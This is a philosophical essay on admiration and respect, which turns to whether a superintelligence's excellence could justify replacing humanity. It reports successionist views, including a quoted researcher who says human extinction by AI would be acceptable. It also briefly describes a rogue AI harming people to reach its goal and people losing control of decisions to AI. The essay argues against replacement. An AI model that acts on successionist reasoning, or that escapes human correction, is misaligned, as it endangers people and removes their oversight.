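Psychologists have tested what people want to do after witnessing excellence. Algoe and Haidt, in *Witnessing excellence in action* (2009), use "admiration" only for the response to skill or talent, and call the response to moral goodness "elevation". In one experiment, they randomly assigned 130 people from the University of Virginia to watch one of three short films, then asked what it made them want to do.

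| Film | Viewers | Wanted to emulate the person or people shown | Other wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trevor, who as a boy set up a homeless shelter | 39 | 51% | 38% wanted to help other people |
| The basketball player Michael Jordan | 46 | 28% | 43% wanted to exercise; 35% wanted to pursue success in work or study |
| Three comedians | 45 | 9% | No clear pattern |

The emulation account explains people's responses to Trevor better than their responses to Jordan, which suits Zagzebski, whose exemplars are moral. More people responded to Jordan by wanting to exercise than by wanting to emulate him. They seem to have taken his excellence as encouragement to do better in their own lives.

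Most of the participants then kept records for three weeks. Those in the admiration group wrote a report whenever they saw or heard about someone exceeding a standard of performance. They often wanted to emulate the person, praise them or tell others about them. But Algoe and Haidt discarded 106 of this group's 199 reports, many because participants had written about their own achievements or something negative. That left 31 people in the group.

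In another experiment, 109 students at the University of North Carolina wrote a letter about someone's skill, a kindness someone had done them, or how they travelled to class. Algoe and Haidt asked 59 of them about their motives. Those who had written about skill rated their wish to improve themselves at 6.0 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with about 5.0 in each of the other groups.

Other psychologists soon reported a conflicting result. In four studies, published in *Why envy outperforms admiration*, van de Ven, Zeelenberg and Pieters (2011) found that benign envy led people to improve themselves but admiration didn't. Benign envy makes people want what someone else has without wishing her harm. When people thought improvement would be hard, comparing themselves with someone better made them admire that person more but didn't motivate them to do better. This fits Kierkegaard's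 remark, quoted in *Happy Self-Surrender and Unhappy Self-Assertion*, that admiration is happy self-surrender and envy is unhappy self-assertion.

Van de Ven, one of the three, later changed his mind. In *Envy and Admiration* (2017), he asked 162 Americans and 183 Dutch students to recall a time when someone else was better off than they were. He concluded that admiration goes with wanting to improve and wanting to be close to the other person. He suggests that the earlier studies may have had too few participants to detect the effect. They also measured specific efforts, such as planned hours of study, while admiration may work more slowly and only in areas people care about.

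His evidence is correlational, and he measured admiration with a single question. He also asked about people who were better off, not people who had done something excellent, so some participants may have been thinking of a friend's car or salary. Still, his evidence and Algoe and Haidt's experiments together make it fairly likely that admiration often leads people to want to improve themselves.

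There is less evidence about what admirers go on to do. In *Observing prosociality and talent*, Gibhardt, Hepach and Henderson (2024) showed 182 children in New Zealand, aged six and a half to eight and a half, one film about kindness and one about talent. After each film, the children could answer algebra questions to earn food for people in need. The researchers had predicted that children would keep going longer after the film about kindness, but they found no difference. The study had no neutral film, so it isn't clear whether either film made the children more helpful.

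Extreme excellence may not prompt people to improve themselves. *Relations of admiration and adoration with other emotions and well-being* distinguishes admiration for someone whom others could in principle match from adoration for someone who seems superhuman. People who adore someone want to please or unite with them but don't expect to become like them. According to *Elevation, an emotion for prosocial contagion*, witnessing great skill doesn't necessarily make people want to reward the skilled person either. If she is hard to reach but teaches freely elsewhere, they may do better to learn from her there. For example, an ambitious student might watch Sofia's online lessons without ever writing to her.

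None of the motives that Algoe and Haidt report is a wish for more players like Jordan, whoever they might be. The viewers who wanted to exercise wanted to be fitter themselves. Someone who wanted as many great players as possible might do better to pay for children's coaching than to exercise.

### From a motive to a reason

Even if every admirer wanted more violinists like Sofia, it wouldn't follow that they had reason to produce them. Van de Ven found that people who feel malicious envy tend to want the envied person to fail, and nobody takes this as evidence that we have reason to make people fail.

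Experiments can still count against a theory of what admiration is. If they showed that hardly anyone wants to emulate the people they admire, Zagzebski would have to revise her account. But whether admirers should act on that desire depends on what they admire and what acting on it would involve.

A promoter may reply that malicious envy is a bad attitude, whereas Daniel's admiration is fitting. But a fitting attitude can also move people to do the wrong thing. Fear of the bear is fitting, yet it can make someone run when she ought to stand still. The danger gives her reason to avoid being hurt, and running is sensible only if it helps her do that. Similarly, we can't infer what Sofia's excellence gives Daniel reason to do just from what his admiration moves him to do.

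In *Ideals and Idols*, Antti Kauppinen recalls hearing Martha Nussbaum lecture when he was a new graduate student. When a man in the audience raised what he clearly thought was a devastating objection, Nussbaum said there were six reasons why it was wrong and spent the next five to ten minutes giving them in long, beautiful sentences. A student who admires this has good reason to listen closely, and perhaps to learn to argue as well as she does. He may also have reason to support a philosophy department, so that more people can learn to think clearly, but he would have that reason even if he had never admired Nussbaum.

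The same is true of Daniel. He has some reason to pay for a gifted child's violin lessons, because the child would love to play and other people would enjoy hearing her. The tradition of playing Bach also needs new players to survive. Hearing Sofia may have made him notice these reasons, but they come from the child, the listeners and the tradition.

### Greater excellence and greater claims

It doesn't follow from this that Sofia's excellence entitles her to more than other people. A distinction the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977 shows why. He started from a puzzle that Lingle describes in *Rethinking Respect*. Everyone is entitled to respect, yet a surgeon who fakes her results loses it.

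Darwall answers by distinguishing two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is a positive appraisal of a person, or of how she does something. Recognition respect means "giving appropriate consideration or recognition to some feature of its object" (quoted in Mordacci, *A Short History and Theory of Respect*) when deciding what to do. I can show recognition respect for a friend's decision to sell her house by not interfering, even if I think the decision is foolish.

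Pelser (2023) says that the recognition respect we owe people as people rests on their equal moral worth, whereas how much appraisal respect someone deserves depends on how her excellences and achievements compare with other people's.

Suppose Sofia arrives at a hospital with a broken wrist, and so does Hugo, a mediocre violinist in the town orchestra, whose injury is worse. The doctor may admire Sofia's playing far more than Hugo's, but this gives her no reason to treat Sofia first. Raz said something similar about the nurse who owed Marta, the cellist, no more respect than she owed Viktor. The doctor might worry that thousands of people will miss Sofia's concerts, but that reason comes from Sofia's listeners and doesn't show that she matters more than Hugo.

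People may make this mistake because admiration for one quality tends to spread to other things about a person. Archer and Matheson describe someone who learns that a short-tempered colleague spends his free time helping sick children, and begins to see his temper as a harmless quirk. Similarly, someone overwhelmed by Sofia's playing may start to feel that her wrist, her time and her political opinions are all worth more than Hugo's.

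Lingle thinks that even the kind of respect that varies with merit requires more than a positive appraisal. She imagines a man called Stony who admires a woman's virtues but doesn't care at all what the woman thinks of him. According to Lingle, respecting someone in this sense means being inclined to see things from their perspective because one values that perspective. She also argues that recognition respect for people derives from this attitude. Mordacci similarly holds that equal respect is based on an older, hierarchical kind, which involves deferring to someone's superior power, rank or virtue.

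Even if respect for superiority comes first, neither Lingle nor Mordacci concludes that superior people have stronger claims. Lingle says that people's rights don't depend on their merits. Mordacci bases equal respect on people's shared autonomy and rationality, and says that we tend to accept hierarchies only insofar as they don't violate that respect.

*Admiring Animals* explores whether admiration could ground the moral status of animals and lead people to treat them better. Admiration may well improve how people treat animals, since those who admire falcons may take more trouble to protect them. It seems less promising as a basis for moral status, because pain is no less bad for a battery hen than for a falcon, even though the hen is harder to admire.

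### Admiring a violinist who doesn't exist yet

People can admire what no longer exists. Daniel can admire Paganini, who died in 1840, for what he did. How long someone stays admirable is a harder question. Archer and Matheson observe in *Admiration over Time* that in some cases a person seems to stay admirable for ever, while in others she seems to stop being admirable within her lifetime if she changes enough.

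Future violinists are different because there isn't yet anyone for Daniel to admire. According to Archer and Matheson, a person is a fitting target of admiration only if she has done or made something excellent or has an excellent trait. A violinist who hasn't been conceived yet meets none of these conditions. Daniel can imagine her, look forward to her concerts and predict that he would admire her. He can also admire existing things connected with her, such as a well-designed plan for a music school.

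Someone might object that if a great violinist will certainly be born in 2090, her playing will be just as real as Paganini's was. Perhaps Daniel could then admire her in advance, though he would find it hard to know what he was admiring. But if her existence depends on Daniel's choice, her excellence can't already give him a reason to create her, because if he decides not to, there will never be any playing of hers that merits admiration.

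The promoter's best reply is that the violinist would merit admiration if she existed, and that a world with more admirable things in it is better. But the second claim applies the teleological view and doesn't follow from anything about admiration. Scanlon, Raz and Anderson can accept that people would have reason to admire her if she existed, and deny that this gives anyone a reason to create her.

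Creating more players like Sofia might not give people more to admire. Some philosophers think that admiring something partly involves seeing it as rare or extraordinary. If they're right, and everyone played as well as Sofia, her playing would sound just as beautiful, but nobody would admire it as they do now. A promoter could answer that he wants more beautiful music. But then his reason would come from the music's beauty and the pleasure of hearing it, not from its being admirable.

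### The leader's chair

Admiring Sofia can sometimes count in favour of giving her something Hugo has. Suppose Hugo leads the town orchestra's violins, his contract is ending, and they both audition for the post. If Sofia plays better and would lead well, the orchestra has good reason to choose her, because it needs a leader who can help it play well. If the audition was fair, nobody has wronged Hugo, though he may be bitterly disappointed.

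Honours work in a similar way. Archer and Matheson point out that honouring someone takes up space and attention, which are limited. If the orchestra puts Sofia's face on its posters, there may be no room for Hugo's. He can't reasonably complain, as long as people don't conclude that he matters less than she does.

Suppose a foundation offers the town thirty violinists as good as Sofia, on condition that Hugo and all the other ordinary players give up the violin and disband their string quartets. The town would have much more excellent playing, and most concerts would be better. If the value of excellent playing were only something to be promoted, that value would be a strong reason to accept the offer, although a promoter would also have to count what the ordinary players would lose.

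Daniel can admire Sofia as much as anyone does without seeing her playing as a reason to silence Hugo. Her partita wouldn't be any better if Hugo stopped playing. Daniel's admiration gives him reason to listen to her, praise her, help preserve her recordings and perhaps learn from her. He can still go to hear Hugo's quartet, which plays slightly out of tune.

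## Would a superintelligence's excellence justify creating it at humanity's expense?

The foundation that offered the town thirty great violinists asked Hugo and the other ordinary players only to give up music. Successionists would accept a far larger sacrifice. They believe it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. They usually have in mind a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person at nearly every intellectual task.

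### The worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm and hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity, calls such a system a "worthy successor". In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Sutner quotes Faggella's written definition, under which a worthy successor would surpass all of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". Faggella also said on Sutner's podcast that keeping "the torch of life" alive would mean a post-human intelligence that could populate galaxies and perhaps escape into other dimensions.

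He used the torch image again at a symposium in New York in September 2025, which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes. He suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is currently the torch that carries this flame but may not be the best carrier. If AI could take the flame much further and have blissful experiences that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience, which included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, applauded loudly. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter afterwards that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

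Faggella's view is partly a prediction. He said on Sutner's podcast that humanity will probably fade out soon after AI reaches human-level general ability, and that we may at best arrange "a nice way of bowing out". Someone could believe this and still wish humanity could stay. The successionists Vox describes go further. They think AI could become our moral superior, and that it would then be wrong to hold it back for our own sake.

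### From excellence to replacement

None of these remarks is a complete argument, but one can supply the missing steps:

1. A superintelligence would be more excellent than humanity.
2. Excellence merits admiration.
3. We have reason to bring about what merits admiration, and the more excellent it is, the stronger the reason.
4. In this case, that reason outweighs the reasons against the loss to humanity.

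It would follow that we should create the superintelligence even at humanity's expense.

The first step isn't obvious. People admire intelligence and many kinds of capability, but the ability to survive isn't much of an excellence on its own. Tardigrades can survive being frozen and dried out, and nobody thinks they should inherit the Earth. Faggella's "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other three qualities, and it isn't clear why it would. A capable and intelligent fraudster lacks moral value in the sense of goodness. If "moral value" instead means mattering for one's own sake, Sofia doesn't matter more than Hugo just because she plays better. But the argument is more interesting if the superintelligence would be conscious, wise and kind, so it is worth granting that it would be.

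A successionist could leave out admiration and just claim that the more valuable thing ought to exist. This simpler argument would assume the teleological view, which Scanlon, Raz and Anderson deny. The argument from admiration at least starts from a premise all three accept, that excellent things can merit admiration.

### Three objections to the third step

Scanlon, Raz and Anderson did not write about superintelligence in developing these theories, so any answer on their behalf applies their views to a new question. Philosophers have published little that applies the contrast between respecting and promoting value to AI. Most of the debate about AI successors to humanity concerns whose interests count and who should be in charge.

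Scanlon would reject the third step. He would ask which features of the superintelligence give people reasons, and what they are reasons to do. Suppose it could prove theorems that no mathematician has been able to prove and write better music than Bach. Mathematicians would have reason to study the proofs, and everyone else would have reason to listen to the music. These are also good reasons to build it, but they are reasons for people who want to understand mathematics or hear music, and replacement would remove those people. The superintelligence might enjoy its own music, but then the reason would come from its enjoyment, which isn't what the third step claims.

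Raz would reject the third step too, and his theory raises a problem for the fourth. For Raz, making things is a form of engagement, which is generally optional, while respect gives everyone a duty not to destroy people. The fourth step therefore sets an optional act against this duty. If Paulo may not burn a rival's manuscript to help his aunt's novel, people certainly may not kill to make room for a better mind.

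A successionist might use Raz's theory to argue that a superintelligence would merit more respect than we do. Raz thinks people merit respect because they are valuers, and a superintelligence might appreciate music, mathematics and other minds much better than we do. But if Viktor is owed as much respect as Marta, although her life contains more that is worthwhile, it's hard to see why a being with greater powers of appreciation should be owed more than either. Rawls made a similar point about equality using a circle. Some points inside it are nearer the centre than others, but they are all equally inside. The successionist can ask why the edge shouldn't lie above us, at a level that only a superintelligence reaches. Raz could reply that it lies where a being can first recognise that anything is worth caring about. That seems a more natural place, though he would need to defend it further.

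Anderson would reject the third step and also doubt that the first and fourth make sense. Both involve comparing the excellence of a superintelligence with everything humanity would lose, as though a single scale could measure them. But admiring brilliance, loving one's children and respecting strangers are different ways of caring. A father has no reason to love his daughter less when he meets a cleverer child.

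Anderson would also have reason to object to the image of the torch. A torch matters only because of its flame, so we can drop it once we have lit a better one. Anderson explains value in the opposite order, holding that the existence of consciousness matters because conscious beings do. The image is also misleading because one torch can light another. If Viktor dies tonight and an engineer switches on a conscious machine tomorrow, Viktor's consciousness doesn't continue in the machine. Only the state of affairs in which something is conscious continues.

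### What could people reasonably reject?

Scanlon's further objection comes from contractualism, his theory of right and wrong. It holds that an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. As well as protecting their own interests, the people judging these principles want to find ones that others with the same aim could also accept.

To test a principle, we compare the burdens on people in different positions if everyone were free to act on it with the burdens if everyone had to follow a stricter principle instead. If the permissive principle would burden someone much more heavily than the stricter one would burden anyone, that person can reasonably reject it. Each objection has to come from an individual's point of view, so people can't add their objections together or object on behalf of the universe.

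In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting very painful electric shocks. To rescue him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering. If we could add up the viewers' disappointment, a big enough audience would justify leaving him there.

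Suppose a principle permitted people to create a superintelligence that kills everyone, as long as the superintelligence is excellent enough. Anyone alive could reject this principle, because they would die, and their children probably would too. A principle forbidding its creation would burden the engineers, who would have to give up a project they care about, but that is a much smaller loss. It wouldn't burden the superintelligence, because if the engineers obey, there will never be a superintelligence to miss out on anything.

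Successionists may say that this is too convenient, because a being that doesn't exist can never object. But people who will exist can object under this theory. For example, a family that will one day live on a poisoned field can object to a principle that permits the poisoning.

In practice, an AI company would be more likely to impose a risk of death than certain death. People put up with many risks that others impose on them. Planes fly over my house, and one might crash into it, but I can fly too, and I benefit when other people do. It would be much harder to justify putting my life at risk so that something splendid might exist in my place.

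None of this will persuade a promoter who thinks a superintelligence's value could justify wronging eight billion people. Scanlon claims only that contractualism covers what we owe to each other, not the whole of morality. Contractualism also protects living people without obliging them to keep humanity going, so it allows one kind of replacement. Suppose a superintelligence gave everyone good arguments for not having children, without deceiving or pressuring anyone, and the last human being died in comfort 120 years later. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has argued that extinction of this sort wouldn't be wrong under contractualism.

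### Dying out and being gone

Someone who thinks human extinction would be bad might mean that dying out would be bad, or that the absence of people afterwards would be. Philosophers disagree about whether that absence would be bad at all, and an excellent successor would matter differently on each view.

| View of extinction | What would be bad about it | What an excellent successor would change |
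|---|---|---|
| Only the process matters | Suffering and early deaths | Nothing, if people suffered or died early to make way for it |
| The absence of people matters too | Also the loss of future happiness, or of things like science, art and friendship | It could make up for some of the loss, depending on what the loss is |
| The absence of people would be an improvement | Suffering and early deaths, for most who hold this view | It would depend on whether the successor suffered or did as much damage as people do |

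The successor argument mostly concerns the second row. If the loss is an amount of happiness, enough happy machines could make up for it completely. But if we would miss people dancing the tango or laughing with their oldest friends, machines could make up for the loss only by doing much the same things, and perhaps not even then.

*Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) discusses Richard Kraut's argument that we should keep humanity going because future people would enjoy great benefits. It reports Murphy's objection that this argument could end up justifying extinction, because it would favour our descendants ceasing to be human if they could enjoy even greater benefits that way. The objection should worry anyone who defends humanity's survival by pointing to the benefits of human life.

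People may also disagree about what "human" means here. Some philosophers count any descendants of ours with a comparable moral status as human, even machines. On that definition, AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. So two people who both say they want to prevent human extinction may want very different things, and the researcher at Vox's symposium might sincerely have said the same.

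### A better forest

Some critics of successionism reply with a parable. You are walking through a forest when someone tells you he could build a much "forestier" one, with greener, plastic plants and drones for birds. You say you like real plants. He asks what you like about them, and you say that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. He promises plastic plants that do all of this better, and calls you backward for wanting the old ones.

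The parable rightly suggests that nobody can say exactly what makes a forest good, so anyone who maximised a list of properties would probably lose something that wasn't on it. The same is likely true of love, happiness and a good human life. Faggella's definition lists rather few properties, so it probably omits something valuable.

Some readers pointed out that the parable's argument is too easy because the new forest is plastic. They asked why the new forest couldn't have living trees as tall as redwoods, with peaches and walnuts growing on them, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and bears that never attack anyone. Many American forests are already poor replacements for the ones that stood before loggers felled the old trees and a fungus killed almost all the chestnuts. One reader would be delighted if the better forest existed somewhere, and would let it replace several worse ones,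 though not every forest on Earth.

This seems right about forests, and defenders of respect can agree. Someone who values forests may well have reason to grow a richer one, and clearing a thin plantation to make room for it needn't be disrespectful. But suppose a village stands in the plantation, and the new forest can only grow if somebody kills the villagers. The quality of the trees would no longer matter much. A better forest or a better mind can be worth having, but the parable and the reply both leave out the people who would have to be removed to make room for it.

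### Preferring one's own kind

Other opponents of replacement appeal to partiality. I wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise my sister so that a smarter, kinder and happier person could take her place, and I don't need to show that she is objectively better than the replacement. In the same way, people may prefer that humanity continues even if something more impressive could succeed it. They could still accept gradual changes to human beings over many generations, provided that each generation came from the last and welcomed the next.

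Critics reply that we shouldn't always act on a natural preference. Many people feel an urge to hurt their rivals and rightly try to control it. We also love people who aren't our biological relatives, and some people might come to love an AI as they love a grandchild. A bigger problem is that if we are entitled to prefer humanity because it is ours, a superintelligence is apparently entitled to prefer its own kind, and it would be better able to impose its preference.

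Raz's limit on attachments helps with this last problem, since people may favour what they are attached to only as far as respect allows. My sister's claim not to be killed doesn't come from my love for her, because a stranger must respect it too. A superintelligence that understood what people are would have the same reason not to kill her, however fond it was of other superintelligences. Vox's reporter writes that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us." This seems too weak a reason not to kill people, since Viktor's nurse mustn't kill him even though he doesn't speak to his brother and has lost touch with nearly everyone.

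Partiality matters more if humanity could die out without anyone being wronged. The attachments Handfield had in mind would then be reasons to keep humanity going. A woman who wants grandchildren, or wants people to go on speaking Welsh, has such a reason even if an impartial outsider doesn't share it.

### Machines as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça defend AI successors but don't think people should make way for them. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, so human extinction would be a loss for the universe and we should try to prevent it. If a changing climate or an incurable virus one day brings humanity close to extinction, they think we should try to pass on our value to humanoid robots that learn our most important characteristics by imitating us.

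Much of this is compatible with putting respect first. Nobody dies to make room for the robots, and the reason to build them comes from the worth of humanity, not from the robots' greater excellence. It's harder to see how the value of people could pass to anything else. If Viktor's value calls for respect for Viktor, a robot that has learned his mannerisms can't inherit it. But people could hand down what they have made. If the last people on Earth taught robots their songs and languages, they would be saving something worth preserving, just as old dancers do when they teach the tango.

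Lavazza and Vilaça also consider a superintelligence that destroys humanity. They suggest that even this might count as a "super-successor", because people made and educated it, and they compare it to Cain, who killed his brother Abel and had both good and bad descendants. The comparison doesn't help much, because although Cain's good descendants may be some consolation for Abel's murder, they didn't give Cain a reason to commit it.

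In a commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler describes the proposal as an insurance policy. One worry is that the money might be better spent on preventing extinction. Another is that the policy wouldn't cover rogue AI. If friendly AI systems could stop a rogue superintelligence from interfering with the robots, they could presumably also stop it from killing us. Erler also doubts that a rogue superintelligence would be a satisfactory successor. In the usual scenarios it is a powerful tool, probably not conscious, that pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, such as giving everyone cancer to find a cure sooner.

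Erler's main doubt is about consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça ask that our heirs be sentient or rational, which would allow heirs that reason but feel nothing. Erler asks whether you would want to live for many more years if you spent them like a sleepwalker, playing the piano or writing extraordinarily well but completely unaware of it. Few people would. Erler also imagines a world run by systems like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess. They keep advancing science and culture, but no conscious being notices. It is doubtful that such a world has much value. Erler thinks the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

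This is a problem for Faggella as well. He wants the successor to carry the flame of consciousness, but capability, intelligence and the ability to survive don't show that a system has any experiences. If it had none, replacing us with it would end the consciousness he wants to preserve.

### Why a promoter might refuse

Someone who thinks value is only to be promoted can still oppose replacing humanity. They can share Erler's doubt, which is serious if the alternative is eight billion people who are certainly conscious. Moore ranked personal affection very highly, so he would also have considered whether the superintelligence had friends.

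A promoter can also hold that people's lives count for more from a human point of view, just as Hurka holds that Tom's happiness counts for more from Nadia's. But a large enough number of machines could still outweigh humanity. Suppose I count each living person a thousand times as heavily as a conscious machine. Eight billion people then count for as much as eight trillion machines, and successionists tend to imagine much larger populations. To rule out replacement altogether, I would need an independent constraint against killing people, which a teleologist about value can accept.

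Another reason for an impartial promoter to refuse is that there is plenty of room. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could become more virtuous than people as well as cleverer and quicker. In this proposal, the systems should be willing to change their values when they find good moral arguments, and should first prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company.

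Bentham's Bulldog thinks a great deal depends on this. If there are moral truths, a world that follows them could be more than ten times as good as one based on a compromise between reasonable moral theories, which could be more than ten times as good as one guided by no theory. These are only guesses, and they partly reflect how much plausible theories disagree. On one theory, every additional happy life makes the world better, so the best future might contain enormous numbers of barely happy minds. That same future could be worse than nothing on another, which counts only lives above a certain level of happiness as improvements. A promoter who doesn't know which theory is true should hesitate before making an irreversible change.

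Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which people keep the resources near Earth and the distant parts of space are used to produce as much value as possible. Someone who aims to promote value would then lose very little by keeping humanity. Promoting value supports replacing humanity only if people and the superintelligence can't both exist, and the successor argument gives no reason to think they can't.

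People would still lose control over most important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog compares this with electing representatives to make decisions for us. But voters can vote their representatives out at the next election, and it isn't clear that they could do the same with a superintelligence. Contractualism has no simple answer here, since people would have to weigh the control they lost against what they gained. Most of us would probably let a wise AI manage hospital waiting lists, but we would object more strongly if it decided who could have children.

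### What a successionist can still say

The successionist's best remaining argument is about pleasure. Scanlon finds the teleological view somewhat plausible for pleasure, so he may have to admit some reason to create a superintelligence that would be blissfully happy. Frick would deny even this, since he thinks our reasons to make someone happy depend on that person's existing. Even if the reason is real, it has nothing to do with excellence. A computer full of simple, contented minds might contain more pleasure than one brilliant mind, and the argument would then favor replacing us with the simple minds. And if no number of happy football fans could justify leaving Jones in pain, a large amount of machine happiness wouldn't justify killing him.

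There can also be excellent reasons to create a superintelligence if nobody has to be sacrificed. It might help cure diseases or discover what dark matter is. In *Joe Carlsmith*, the notes to an episode of his podcast, Faggella describes similar thinking from Carlsmith, who has written about the philosophy of AI. Carlsmith suggests that the worthy successor might be a wiser civilisation, and he treats AI as a set of tools that could help people think more clearly about what is good. Greta had reasons like these for making bowls. They are reasons to make something for people, and they can be very strong without depending on how excellent the thing would be.

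If a conscious superintelligence existed, people would owe it respect. They would have to acknowledge its value even if they found it frightening or dull, and regretting its creation wouldn't justify destroying it. Faggella gives the British cosmologist's further view in the title of his episode *Martin Rees*: "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". But respecting someone doesn't usually require stepping aside for them. Hugo can respect Sofia and still live in his own house, play in his own quartet and vote against her in local elections.

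The question gets harder if there are many conscious machines. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* reviews three recent books about how far moral concern should extend, by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane. Taken at face value, some of their principles could make humanity a much lower priority, although all three books recommend fairly cautious steps for now. Scanlon's theory could have a similar result, because once the machines exist, they can reasonably reject principles too. He also allows numbers to break ties, so if we can save either one person or two others from equally serious harm, we should save the two. If a power cut forced a choice between a town of ten thousand people and a data centre with a million conscious minds, and each mind had as much to lose as each person, his theory might require saving the data centre.

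Those minds would have no such claim if nobody had created them, so the data centre's owners would need to ask before building it whether there will be enough electricity for everyone.
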